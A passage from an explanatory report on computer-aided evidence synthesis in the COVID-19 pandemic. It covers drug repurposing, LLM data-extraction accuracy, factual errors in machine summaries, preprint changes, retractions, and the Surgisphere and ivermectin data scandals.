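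RECOVERY also lowered the estimated benefit. Baricitinib belongs to a class of anti-inflammatory drugs called JAK inhibitors. Abani and colleagues pooled the eight earlier trials of these drugs and found a 43% reduction in deaths. Adding RECOVERY, which had more than twice as many deaths as the other eight together, cut the estimate to 20%. A living review that stopped in 2021 would have overstated the benefit about twofold. *Baricitinib statistically significantly reduced COVID-19-related mortality* (Manoharan and Lee, 2024) pooled placebo-controlled trials and also found a reduction, so baricitinib's benefit is well supported.

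It is much less certain that baricitinib works for the reason BenevolentAI gave. Doctors had an independent reason to try JAK inhibitors, because these drugs suppress signals that are raised in severe COVID-19. The graph's distinctive prediction was that baricitinib would also keep the virus out of cells. The hospital trials can't separate the two effects. Five of the eight earlier trials tested ruxolitinib or tofacitinib, and the figures above suggest that ruxolitinib would barely inhibit AAK1. Smith and colleagues argue that the pattern of trial results hints at an antiviral effect, but they call this speculation. Baricitinib may work partly or entirely for reasons other than the one BenevolentAI gave.

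### One success among hundreds of proposals

Baricitinib became famous because it succeeded, so it alone can't show how often such proposals succeed. *Novel Drug Design for Treatment of COVID-19* reviewed 267 computational studies, which together proposed about 260 existing drugs. Among the most common proposals were two HIV drugs that doctors give together, ritonavir (eight studies) and lopinavir (six). The RECOVERY trial tested the combination in 2020 and found no reduction in deaths.

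Most proposals never got that far. Smith and colleagues describe another group's knowledge graph, which produced a list of 41 approved drugs. Anti-inflammatory steroids on the list helped patients, hydroxychloroquine generally did not, and as far as Smith and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had tested the rest in randomised trials. Imami, McCullumsmith and O'Donovan (2021), in *Strategies to identify candidate repurposable drugs*, count almost 1,500 papers on repurposing drugs for COVID-19, at a time when the FDA had fully approved one drug, remdesivir. They also note that teams using much the same gene-expression data arrived at hundreds of different candidates, although many belonged to the same few classes.

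The success rate of computer-proposed drugs is therefore unknown. One in 260 would be too low, because it counts untested drugs as failures and leaves out at least one other computer-proposed drug that worked, dexamethasone. Counting only the drugs that reached trials would give too high a rate, because doctors chose those drugs partly for reasons unrelated to the computer's ranking. Some published rates use an easier measure of success. *An interaction-based drug discovery screen explains known SARS-CoV-2 inhibitors* reports that 17% of its predictions succeeded, but it counted a prediction as successful if the drug acted on a viral protein, not if it cured patients. It also reports that several similar studies had no validation.

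The gap persists with newer methods. Hazra and Anandaram (2026), in *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, find that studies still concentrate on ranking candidates and often neglect dose, safety and independent tests. A longer list of candidates is of limited use when places in good trials are scarce.

### How accurately language models extract data now

Language models can now extract different kinds of fact without a separate program for each, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fact. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* used the same prompt to ask four models (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Sonar Pro) for 22 facts from each of 91 papers on AI for brain scans. Experts had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

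| Kind of field | Exact matches, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Simple categories | 89–93% |
| Facts to pull from the text | 47–63% |
| Clinical judgment, or combining several parts of a paper | 3–16% |
| All 22 fields | 47–56% |

Exact matching is a harsh test. All four models scored zero on one field, the main performance measure reported in each paper, because the experts had recorded the answers in a different form. Some of the other answers marked wrong probably also differed only in wording, and a reviewer would accept them. But the most common error was misclassification, where the model put something in the wrong category, which is more than a difference in wording.

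Even with 90% accuracy per field, only about 35% of the rows in a ten-column table will be entirely correct if errors are independent ($0.9^{10} = 0.35$). A reviewer who checks nothing will have a mistake in roughly two studies out of three.

Very high scores for data extraction may reflect how easy the requested information is to find. In an October 2026 letter, *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, Challener and O'Horo (2026) criticise a trial that reported 100% accuracy in extracting data from papers on infectious diseases. OpenAI's o3 model had read the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in seven fields, such as the place, the theme and a short summary. It could have filled in all seven from the abstract, and none covered an effect size or the number of patients behind it.

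A meta-analysis needs those missing numbers, and they are easy to confuse. The main table in the RECOVERY paper gives two counts of deaths in the baricitinib group, 514 of 4,148 and 475 of 4,014. The second excludes patients who were already on a mechanical ventilator when they joined the trial. A model that extracted the second count for a review of all hospital patients would be quoting the paper accurately but giving the wrong figure.

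For now, a model can reasonably fill in the country, the study design and other simple categories, with a person checking a sample. A person should check every number that goes into the pooled estimate, along with the group, dose and time point it belongs to. A person should also be the first to fill in fields that need judgment, such as whether two trials defined an outcome in the same way. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) likewise recommends automating some extraction tasks more than others, with expert oversight.

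According to the same benchmark, people also often make extraction errors, which is why Cochrane uses two extractors. A model could be one of the two. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) use two models from different companies on the same 48 fields. As in screening, a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a confusing table may mislead both. A second extractor, human or machine, also cannot correct a number that was already false in the paper.

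## Summarising many papers at once

A systematic review ends with a few sentences on what all the studies together found. Software can produce such a summary by copying sentences from the papers (an extractive summary) or by writing new text (an abstractive summary). Extractive summaries contain only real sentences from the literature, but they often read as a disjointed list. Abstractive summaries read smoothly, but *Beyond text* points out that those from early models frequently contradicted their source papers.

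Few teams attempted summaries in 2020. Wang and Lo listed two summarisers, and only CAiRE-COVID, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave users a summary across several papers. The other, Vespa's CORD-19 Search, summarised one paper at a time. The search engine CO-Search also generated summaries, but used them to rank its results.

### From question to summary in 2020

*CAiRE-COVID* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that takes questions such as "What are the risk factors for COVID-19?" A keyword search first fetches paragraphs from CORD-19. Two question-answering models, one trained on six general sets of questions and one on biomedical text, then mark the most likely answer in each paragraph. The program keeps the whole sentence around each answer. It ranks the paragraphs by adding a score for the keywords they share with the question to half of the models'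 confidence.

For the extractive summary, the program turns the question and the answer sentences into vectors and copies the three sentences closest to the question. For the abstractive summary, it uses BART, a language model that generates text from other text. The team had no COVID-19 summaries to train on, so they used a version of BART fine-tuned on news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each of the top paragraphs, BART takes the paragraph, its answer and the question, and writes a short summary. The program then joins the summaries end to end.

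So no step compares one paper with another. If two papers disagreed, the summary might include both claims, a sentence apart, without showing which had more evidence.

The sample output also shows how leaving out a few words can distort a summary. One extracted sentence reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested epilepsy may be a risk factor, "despite the lack of evidence". The abstractive summary contains the same sentence without those five words. The extractive summary kept them, but its third sentence was a question about why some people are more susceptible than others, which the program presumably picked because it closely resembled what the user had typed.

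Medical experts chose CAiRE-COVID as the winner of one Kaggle task. But Su and colleagues had to test its summaries numerically on collections of general documents and debate topics, because nobody had built a test collection for COVID-19. The scores counted words shared with human-written summaries, so leaving out the phrase "despite the lack of evidence" would barely change them.

CO-Search took a different route. Esteva and colleagues trained its summariser on CORD-19 by giving it the opening of each paper's main text and having it predict the abstract. To summarise search results, the program strings together the first four sentences of each retrieved paragraph until it reaches 512 words or word pieces, which is perhaps five paragraphs' worth. The model then writes a summary of fewer than 65 word pieces, or two to three sentences. The final score of a document $d$ is

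$$R(d) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{p \in d}\cos(p, m)\right)\cdot 1.1^{N}\cdot \text{RRF}(d)$$

where $m$ is the vector of the summary, $p$ is the vector of a paragraph in the document, $N$ is the number of extracted answers the document contains, and RRF is its score from reciprocal rank fusion. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A document whose best paragraph has a cosine of 0.8 keeps 90% of its score, and one at 0.2 keeps 60%.

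Adding the summary to the search raised NDCG@10 only slightly, from 0.725 to 0.731. Esteva and colleagues measured the ranking but did not check whether the summaries were true. A false summary may not affect ranking much, because "remdesivir reduces deaths" and "remdesivir does not reduce deaths" would probably match many of the same papers, but its falsity matters a great deal to a doctor who reads it.

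### Why combining studies is harder than shortening one

A paper's abstract usually contains its main point, but a set of twenty papers has no shared abstract. Whoever summarises them has to decide how much weight to give each study, report where the studies disagree, and say what the evidence as a whole supports.

Disagreement is normal. DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *MS2*, give the example of a review on chemotherapy with cisplatin after lung cancer surgery. Some of its trials found that patients lived longer, while others found no survival benefit and recommended against the treatment. Across the thousands of reviews in their dataset, a classifier judged that only 54% of individual findings pointed the same way as the review that cited them. (The classifier makes mistakes of its own, so the true figure could be somewhat different.)

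This invented example has three studies of one drug in hospital patients. Their variances are about right for a disease that kills a fifth of such patients.

| Study | Patients | How patients got the drug | Fall in deaths (percentage points) | Variance | Weight in the pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | Doctors chose | 12 | 32 | 4.5% |
| B | 200 | Doctors chose | 12 | 32 | 4.5% |
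| C | 4,000 | By chance | 0 | 1.6 | 91% |

Studies A and B would each report a statistically significant benefit. A program that gives the three abstracts equal attention might write:

> The drug reduces deaths among hospital patients, although one trial found no significant benefit. Further studies are needed.

This is fluent and on topic, and it sounds suitably cautious. It is also wrong. The formula for a meta-analysis gives

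$$\hat{y} = \frac{12/32 + 12/32 + 0/1.6}{1/32 + 1/32 + 1/1.6} = 1.1 \text{ points},$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points more deaths to 3.5 points fewer. A plain average of the three results would have been 8 points.

Even 1.1 overstates the benefit. In A and B, the doctors may have given the drug to patients who were already more likely to survive, so a careful reviewer would exclude both for a high risk of bias. The remaining trial shows no effect, give or take 2.5 points. An honest summary would report that a trial of 4,000 patients found no effect on deaths, and that two small studies found large benefits but did not assign patients by chance. To write that summary, a program needs the sizes and designs of the studies, which an abstract may give, and must take them into account when weighing the results. A model that has learned to write like a reviewer has not necessarily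 learned to do this.

### How often the summaries were wrong

Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, tested whether BART could write the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. They collected 4,528 reviews and trained the model on 3,619 of them. They gave it the titles and abstracts of the trials in a review, and it had to produce the reviewers' conclusions, which averaged 75 words.

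BART could accept only 1,024 words or word pieces. An average review had ten trials with abstracts of 245 words each, so less than half of the text fitted. The basic version filled the space with titles, then sentences from the starts and ends of abstracts, taking the trials in random order.

The team tried two improvements. One was to mark the passages that described the patients, the treatment, the outcomes and the main finding. The other was to fill the space with large trials at low risk of bias first, using software to estimate both size and bias. A doctor then rated 100 summaries from each of five versions without knowing which version had produced them:

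| Version | Rated fluent | Rated in agreement with Cochrane's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned on the reviews | 90 | 40 |
| The same, after extra training on trial reports | 97 | 34 |
| With key passages marked | 96 | 54 |
| With large, sound trials first | 93 | 46 |
| With both | 88 | 47 |

Marking the key passages helped most, but even that version was wrong nearly half the time. Putting the big trials first helped less than the worked example might suggest, because the order determines which abstracts the model receives, but the model can still treat a trial of 4,000 patients and one of 200 alike.

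The percentages are not very reliable. On ten further reviews, one of the researchers, who is also a doctor, gave accuracy scores that averaged 1.6 points higher on the five-point scale than the other rater's. They disagreed mostly about summaries that mentioned only the lack of reliable evidence when the review also hinted at a benefit. They broadly agreed on which versions were better, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than any single figure.

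Some errors are overgeneralisations, which state a finding more broadly or firmly than the evidence allows. The Cochrane review of inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis concluded that the treatment "probably improves lung function" and reduces flare-ups, but could not estimate the size of the benefit. The model wrote that inhaled antibiotics "are effective" against a particular lung infection in these patients, omitting both the "probably" and the outcomes that the reviewers named. It also added two sentences calling for further trials, which are easy to get right because so many reviews end that way.

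The MS2 dataset is larger, with about 20,000 reviews and 470,000 studies. DeYoung and colleagues also trained BART on it, then compared the direction of effect in its summaries with that in the reviews. They sampled 150 reviews and dropped 17 that made no statement about whether the treatment worked. Their counts for the other 133 can be rearranged like this:

| What the review concluded | Reviews | Summary agreed | Summary wrongly reported a positive effect |
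|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect | 82 | 56 | – |
| No effect | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative effect | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Not enough evidence | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Total | 133 | 67 | 23 |

The summaries agreed with the reviews half the time. A program that always wrote "the treatment works" would have agreed 82 times out of 133, or 62%.

The model did worst in the last row before the total, which covers reviews that had concluded nobody could yet tell. It reported a benefit in almost half of these cases and reported the lack of evidence in only five. Perhaps it had learned that reviews usually reach favourable conclusions, since most of those in the sample did. In the spring of 2020, "not enough evidence" was the right answer to most questions about COVID-19 treatments, so a summariser with this fault would have failed where people most wanted to use one. DeYoung and colleagues said their system was not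 ready for use because it was likely to produce plausible but false summaries.

The problem remained three years into the pandemic. Ramprasad and Marshall (2023), in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials*, built a prototype that finds trials by condition, treatment and outcome, ranks them by size and estimated quality, and summarises the top few. They found the summaries fluent and relevant, but judged them unfit for use because they contained statements that the trials did not support. One of their two models lets the user trace each generated word back to the trials it drew on, which gives readers a way to find errors but doesn't prevent them.

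### Summaries with citations

Meta tried a more ambitious approach with Galactica, a large language model trained on scientific papers. It withdrew the public demonstration in November 2022, within days of launching it, after users showed that the model wrote falsehoods in a confident tone and made up references.

Newer systems mostly use retrieval-augmented generation. The program first searches for relevant passages, and the language model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them. A well-documented example is OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), built at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions. It searches 45 million open-access papers, split into more than 230 million passages of up to 250 words.

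OpenScholar answers a question by first fetching the 100 passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's. It adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar and from a web search limited to academic sites. A re-ranker scores each passage for relevance to the question, and the program keeps the best, with at most three from any one paper. The language model drafts an answer with citations and writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that it covers only one kind of result. If a comment points to a gap, the model writes a new search query, and the program fetches more passages before the next draft. Finally, the model checks that the retrieved passages support each claim that needs a source, and inserts any missing citations.

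This is a great advance on CAiRE-COVID, because the model can compare passages from many papers as it writes. Two details would have caused trouble in 2020, though. The keyword search takes the ten most-cited papers for each set of keywords, and the re-ranking also favours cited papers, which puts a trial posted last week at a disadvantage because it has no citations. Each passage is also a separate block of text, so the one that reports a trial's result may not include the number of patients.

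AI systems invent far fewer references when they use retrieval. Asked to cite recent literature without it, GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations, while OpenScholar, which uses retrieval, produced citations about as accurate as those of human experts. GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current chatbots that search before they answer. *Now in Nature* (2026), from Ai2 (the Allen Institute), still said in February that general-purpose systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources, but Ai2 isn't a neutral source because it helped to build OpenScholar.

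A reference can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists two such failures besides invented studies. A model may attribute a finding to the wrong paper, or it may write what its training data suggests instead of what the retrieved papers found. The second failure seems most likely on well-known subjects, because the training data covers them most.

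Checking every citation catches most of these errors, if someone has the time. Search agents sold as "deep research" tools run many more searches and write longer reports, so there are more citations to check. If 95% of citations supported their sentences, a report with 60 citations would have three that didn't, on average, and only about one report in 20 would have none.

But the summary of the invented drug would get full marks for citation accuracy and still give the wrong answer. Its references are all real. Studies A and B support its statement that the drug reduces deaths, and study C supports its statement that one trial found no benefit. Citation accuracy applies to each sentence separately, while whether a summary gives each study the right weight depends on all the studies together, including any that the search missed.

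### Where models match the experts

Asai and colleagues also asked 16 scientists to compare OpenScholar's answers with 108 written by experts. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small, purpose-trained model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's answers only about 31% of the time when it ran without OpenScholar's search and self-criticism.

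Length may account for some of this advantage. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the experts. The research team attributes the advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth of information, which are easier to achieve in a longer answer. But a longer answer can also contain more mistakes, which a reader comparing two answers may not check for.

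Medical training doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice errors in a summary. Wallace and colleagues tried out three medically trained candidates to rate their summaries and rejected two. Those two gave high scores to everything, including summaries that directly contradicted the Cochrane review beside them.

The human answers were also a modest standard to beat, since the PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who wrote them spent about an hour on each. That is a fair match for what a busy scientist would manage alone, and the result is impressive by that comparison. But nobody in this experiment wrote a systematic review, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that the OpenScholar team says such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

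There is still a good case for using machine summaries. Wallace and colleagues point out that some clinical questions have no up-to-date review. A doctor with such a question must choose between a machine's summary and whatever she can read before the next patient. A summary with citations is useful even if its opening sentence is wrong, as long as she follows them to the 4,000-patient trial.

A review team can arrange the work so that the model never has to weigh the studies. The team extracts and checks the numbers, appraises the studies and computes the pooled effect. It then gives the model the result and the table of studies, and asks for a paragraph. A reviewer can check that paragraph against the table in a few minutes, starting with the direction of the effect and whether "not enough evidence" has become a more favourable conclusion.

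## Preprints, retracted papers and fabricated trials

Checking a summary against a table, or a table against the papers, catches errors that the reviewers or their software introduced, but not errors already in the papers. During the pandemic, reviewers had to cope with results that changed between preprint and journal article, papers that were withdrawn after others had used them, and data that probably never came from real patients. Reviewers can find changed results by reading the latest version, and withdrawn papers by looking for a notice. Fabricated data are harder to detect because the paper may show no sign of them.

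### How much results changed between versions

*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) examined studies of treatments and preventive measures that had appeared by mid-August 2020. It found either a preprint and a journal article or several versions of the preprint for 139 of them. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) followed 152 preprints of randomised trials from 2021, of which journals had published 119 by October 2022.

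| | Oikonomidi and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with versions to compare | 139, of many designs | 119, all randomised trials |
| Any change that the researchers counted | 63 (45%) | 65 (55%) |
| Changed conclusion | 33 (24%) | 2 (2%) |
| What counted as a changed conclusion | A shift between positive, neutral and negative, or in whether the abstract expressed uncertainty | A benefit appeared or disappeared |

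In both studies, roughly half of the papers changed in some way. The studies differ on how often conclusions changed, partly because they counted changes differently (see the last row). If a preprint's abstract claimed that a drug works and the article's abstract claimed only that it might, Oikonomidi and colleagues counted a change and Bai and colleagues did not. The earlier study included observational research and country-level studies of lockdowns, where the analyst has more choices to revise than in a trial. It also covered the first months of the pandemic, when many teams were posting results before they had finished collecting data.

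A third study suggests that restricting the comparison to trials matters a lot. Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, used the same living review as Oikonomidi and colleagues, but looked only at drug trials and continued to July 2022. None of their 109 trials changed its conclusion between preprint and journal article, although in one an effect reversed direction. They excluded 13 trials whose preprints gave interim results, where one would expect the numbers to change most.

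Even when Bai and colleagues found that a trial's main result differed between the preprint and the article, the difference was usually tiny. Among the trials that reported odds ratios, the article's figure was typically 1.01 times the preprint's. Two trials changed their conclusions. One reported a benefit in the article but not in the preprint, after its researchers switched statistical methods. The other trial's researchers withdrew their preprint because of errors in the analysis, and their article reported no benefit.

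Preprints of randomised trials were therefore a good guide to the later journal articles, but reviewers still had to check those articles because a small clarification can matter. *Misleading Meta-Analyses during COVID-19 Pandemic* (Llanaj and Muka, 2022) describes a much-cited analysis of how often people without symptoms infect others. The analysis included a figure from a preprint as if it covered only people who never developed symptoms, but it also covered people who developed them later. The journal version of the preprint, published two months after the analysis, reported the two groups separately. Superseded versions also stay in use. Oikonomidi and colleagues found that when a study had both a preprint and a journal article, the preprint typically received 29% of the citations.

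### The preprints that no journal published

All these comparisons leave out preprints that never became articles. The study by Bai and colleagues had 33 of them. If peer review would have changed none of their conclusions, the rate of change for the whole set is 2 in 152, or about 1%. If it would have changed all of them, the rate is 35 in 152, or 23%. The true rate is probably much nearer 1%, but the data don't establish that.

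There is some evidence that the 33 were weaker. At any time after posting, a trial at low risk of bias was about three times as likely to be published as one at high risk, and a trial with more than 1,000 participants was about twice as likely as one with 200 or fewer. Whether the trial had found a benefit made little difference. However, Davidson and colleagues found that published and unpublished trials in their set were similar. Bai and colleagues included vaccines and other preventive measures as well as drugs, so the two sets aren't fully comparable, and the disagreement is unresolved.

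Nobody knows why most of the 33 preprints stayed unpublished. Journals may have rejected some for good reasons, and some researchers may have moved on to other work. Some of the preprints may have been published later, since half of the unpublished ones had been online for less than about 16 months when the study ended.

A review team could avoid the problem by ignoring preprints, but the median wait between preprint and article was 186 days, and a team that waited would have left out the dexamethasone results in the weeks when doctors most needed them. Bai and colleagues recommend including preprints, appraising them carefully and updating the review when the article appears. That seems right for honest trials, but the most damaging preprint of the pandemic, a trial of ivermectin, never appeared in a journal, so comparisons of preprints with their published articles could not have included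 it.

### Did haste produce more statistical errors?

*Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* (van Aert, Nuijten and colleagues, 2023) tested whether papers written in a hurry contain more mistakes. It paired 533 COVID-19 preprints with 533 on other subjects, matched as far as possible by server, field, month and number of authors. Assistants copied out about 40,000 statistics, and a program checked whether the numbers in each set were consistent with each other. For example, "7% of the patients died (5/100)" is inconsistent, because 5 out of 100 is 5%.

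At least one statistic was inconsistent in 53.7% of the COVID-19 preprints and 51.6% of the matched preprints. Of the individual statistics, 9.1% and 9.4% respectively did not agree with the numbers beside them. Van Aert and colleagues had fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance, and the result is strong evidence that COVID-19 preprints were no worse in this respect, although their error rate was still poor. The matched preprints also date from the pandemic, so their authors may have been under strain too, but the team notes that psychology papers from earlier years have a similar error rate.

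Haste may have harmed the design of studies more than their arithmetic, and a badly designed study can still report consistent numbers. Van Aert and colleagues cite another comparison, in which 41% of COVID-19 articles met a high methodological standard, compared with 73% of articles published in the same journals a year earlier.

Their program first flagged 4,396 inconsistencies, but people who checked them found that 646 (15%) were mistakes in copying the statistics or came from statistics that didn't belong in the sample. A team that runs a checker on machine-extracted data will have to separate errors in the papers from errors made by the software.

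### Surgisphere

Peer review did not stop the first major data scandal of the pandemic, which *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* (O'Mathúna, 2022) recounts. In May 2020, two leading medical journals, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each published a paper that relied on a database owned by Surgisphere, a US company that claimed to collect electronic health records from hospitals around the world. *The Lancet*'s paper covered almost 100,000 patients and reported more deaths and heart problems among those who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were trying against COVID-19. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug, and other trials stopped as well.

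Readers then noticed that the papers included more Australian patients than Australia had diagnosed. Journalists rang Australian hospitals, and none of those they reached had heard of Surgisphere. The company had published medical textbooks until 2019. It refused to let independent experts examine the data, saying this would break its agreements with clients. All the co-authors except the company's owner, Sapan Desai, then retracted both papers and admitted that they had never seen the underlying data.

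There were warning signs about the database a month before the two journals published their papers. An April preprint based on it had reported that 0.7% of patients who took ivermectin died, compared with 18.6% of those who didn't. Carlos Chaccour, a Venezuelan doctor who had worked in Africa, saw that the preprint's data included three African patients on ventilators at a time when Africa had two known cases, neither of them on a ventilator. He also doubted that many African hospitals had the electronic records that the company described.

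The paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that heart disease made COVID-19 more dangerous, which smaller studies had already suggested. Invented data that confirm what doctors believe may attract less scrutiny than surprising data, and they are harder to detect by looking for outliers. The hydroxychloroquine trials restarted and helped to show that the drug doesn't work against COVID-19, but the retracted paper on hydroxychloroquine still did harm by interrupting them.

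### After a retraction

Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, searched for every COVID-19 research article retracted up to 19 December 2020. They found 46, of which 31 were from journals and 15 were from preprint servers. The notices for 15 of the 46 gave no reason for the retraction, and journals were responsible for 12 of these.

Of the 46 retracted articles, 27 were still online somewhere without being marked as retracted, 15 in full and 12 as abstracts. Most copies were on preprint servers or on ResearchGate, a site where scientists share their papers, but a few were in PubMed Central or the World Health Organization's literature collection. CORD-19 drew on those last two collections, so a program that relied on it could have picked up a retracted paper that wasn't marked as one. One article that claimed a link between COVID-19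 and 5G phone networks was available in its original form on at least 60 websites.

Delays in retraction are also a problem. For the 26 articles with usable dates, the median time from publication to retraction was 45.5 days at journals and 10.5 days on preprint servers. A living review that searched every month could easily have included a paper before its retraction. At every update, its team would therefore need to recheck the included studies as well as look for new ones. The review that Davidson and colleagues worked from did this by searching the database of Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks withdrawn papers.

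Software can match a paper's DOI against a retraction database in a fraction of a second, and every search tool should do so. It is less obvious how to handle a match, because authors and journals retract papers for very different reasons. Nine of the 46 retractions were meant to allow an update, such as adding newer data. Another team retracted a case report because they had wrongly thought it was the first of a pregnant woman's death from COVID-19, an error they could have corrected by deleting one sentence. A retraction is a good reason to keep a paper out of a pooled estimate until somebody has read the notice, but it doesn't prove that the data were false.

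### The ivermectin trial

Ivermectin is a cheap and generally safe drug against parasitic worms. In April 2020 a laboratory study found that it stopped the coronavirus from multiplying in cells, though at doses equivalent to 50 to 100 times those approved for people. Peru added the drug to its treatment guidelines in May, and several other Latin American countries followed.

On 13 November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five co-authors posted a preprint on Research Square. It described a randomised trial of ivermectin with 600 participants, which made it one of the largest trials of the drug at the time. Ivermectin appeared to cut deaths by more than 90%. Reardon reports in *Widely used in Latin America, ivermectin legitimacy suffers a blow* that the preprint had more than 150,000 views and accounted for 15.5% of the effect in one meta-analysis that found a large reduction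 in deaths.

A group led by Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool produced another meta-analysis. Paul Sax, an editor at the journal that published it, recounts its history in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). When Hill first presented the results, the risk ratio for death was 0.17. (A risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, so 0.17 means an 83% lower risk of death and 1 means no difference.) Hill had been in direct contact with the researchers behind the largest trial, who repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. The paper passed peer review and appeared in July 2021, reporting a 56% reduction in the risk of death.

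It was undermined within days. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, was reading the Elgazzar preprint for a class assignment when he noticed phrases that also appeared in other publications. In *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, published by Grftr News, he reports that almost the whole introduction seemed to come from other sources, with some words replaced by synonyms. For example, the disease name "severe acute respiratory syndrome" had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome".

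The preprint's third version, from December 2020, linked to a file that the authors described as their original data. Lawrence obtained it and sent it to Nick Brown, an expert on scientific fraud. Kyle Sheldrick, a doctor in Sydney, was already looking into the paper. Between them they found that:

- the paper reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate disease who received standard treatment, while the file had none;
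- almost half of the patients who died had done so before 8 June 2020, when the trial supposedly began;
- about half of the recorded deaths looked like copies of other patients, sometimes with a detail or two altered;
- several patients shared the same misspelling, "coguh";
- some standard deviations were impossible for the ranges given beside them.

The last point needs only arithmetic. The standard deviation measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and it can't be much more than half the distance between the smallest and the largest. If patients' ages run from 20 to 80, a standard deviation of 40 must be wrong.

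Sheldrick also looked at the last digits of about 250 blood measurements. If each digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, about 25 of the measurements should end in 3, but only two or three did. The probability of three or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{250}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{250-k} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 70 million. He could have picked on any of the ten digits, so one in seven million is fairer, and that is still far too small to put down to luck.

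Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, eight months after it appeared. Elgazzar told *Nature* that he had not had a chance to defend his work. Brown and Sheldrick concluded that the data file could not be a true record of a trial. Others have been more careful with the word "fraud", which implies an intention to deceive. Hill's group, for example, calls the study "potentially fraudulent".

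### What was left without the suspect trials

Andrew Bryant, a statistician who had worked on the meta-analysis with the 15.5% share, said that his results would still show a large reduction in deaths from ivermectin without the Elgazzar trial. The arithmetic is plausible, but the conclusion assumes that the other trials were sound, and several had problems. Only two trials in Hill's analysis had found a significant reduction in deaths by themselves. One was Elgazzar's, and in the other the groups differed so much at the start that Lawrence and his collaborators suspected the randomisation had failed.

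Hill offered to retract his paper as soon as he heard the news, and his group reanalysed the trials by quality. The risk ratios for death changed like this:

| Analysis | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill's group, as first presented | 0.17 | 0.08–0.35 |
| Hill's group, as published in July 2021 | 0.44 | Excluded 1 |
| Elgazzar trial alone | 0.08 | 0.02–0.35 |
| Trials at low risk of bias alone | 0.96 | 0.56–1.66 |
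| Hill's group, revised, without trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 | 0.57–1.42 |
| Forty trials, after excluding those at high risk of bias | 0.93 | 0.74–1.18 |

The third and fourth rows come from *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), the group's account of what had gone wrong, and the fifth from the new version of *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021). The last comes from a much later meta-analysis, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*. By then, large trials had tested the drug properly. A University of Oxford trial among patients outside hospital found it ineffective in a largely vaccinated population.

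Some of the positive ivermectin trials may have reported genuine results. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* compared 12 trials, excluding those suspected of fraud, and found that ivermectin's apparent effect on deaths depended on how common a parasitic worm, Strongyloides, was in the region. Steroids given for severe COVID-19 can make this infection deadly. Ivermectin kills the worm, so it could have saved some infected patients without affecting the virus. The analysis included few deaths, and this explanation remains a hypothesis.

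Corrections were slow to reach researchers. In August 2021, Retraction Watch reported in *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* that the journal had published an expression of concern about Hill's paper, but that the paper did not link to it. The same month, an Italian team submitted a new meta-analysis that still included the Elgazzar trial. Cruciani, Pati and colleagues explain in their *Correction* (2021) that they had not known about the trial's withdrawal a few weeks earlier. Without the trial, the apparent reduction in deaths among severely ill patients was no longer significant, but their overall conclusion hardly changed because they had already rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

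PubMed's record of Hill's paper now has both the corrected abstract, with the risk ratio of 0.90, and the label "Retracted Publication". A program that discards everything with that label would lose the correction. Ignoring the label would do no harm here, but would do a great deal of harm in other cases.

### How one false trial creates a benefit

An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose an honest trial finds no effect, with a risk ratio of 1.0, and a fabricated one reports 0.10. Meta-analysts pool the logarithms of risk ratios, so that halving a risk and doubling it count as equally large effects. Let the standard errors on that scale be 0.35 and 0.5. (Squaring a standard error gives the variance.) The pooling formula then gives

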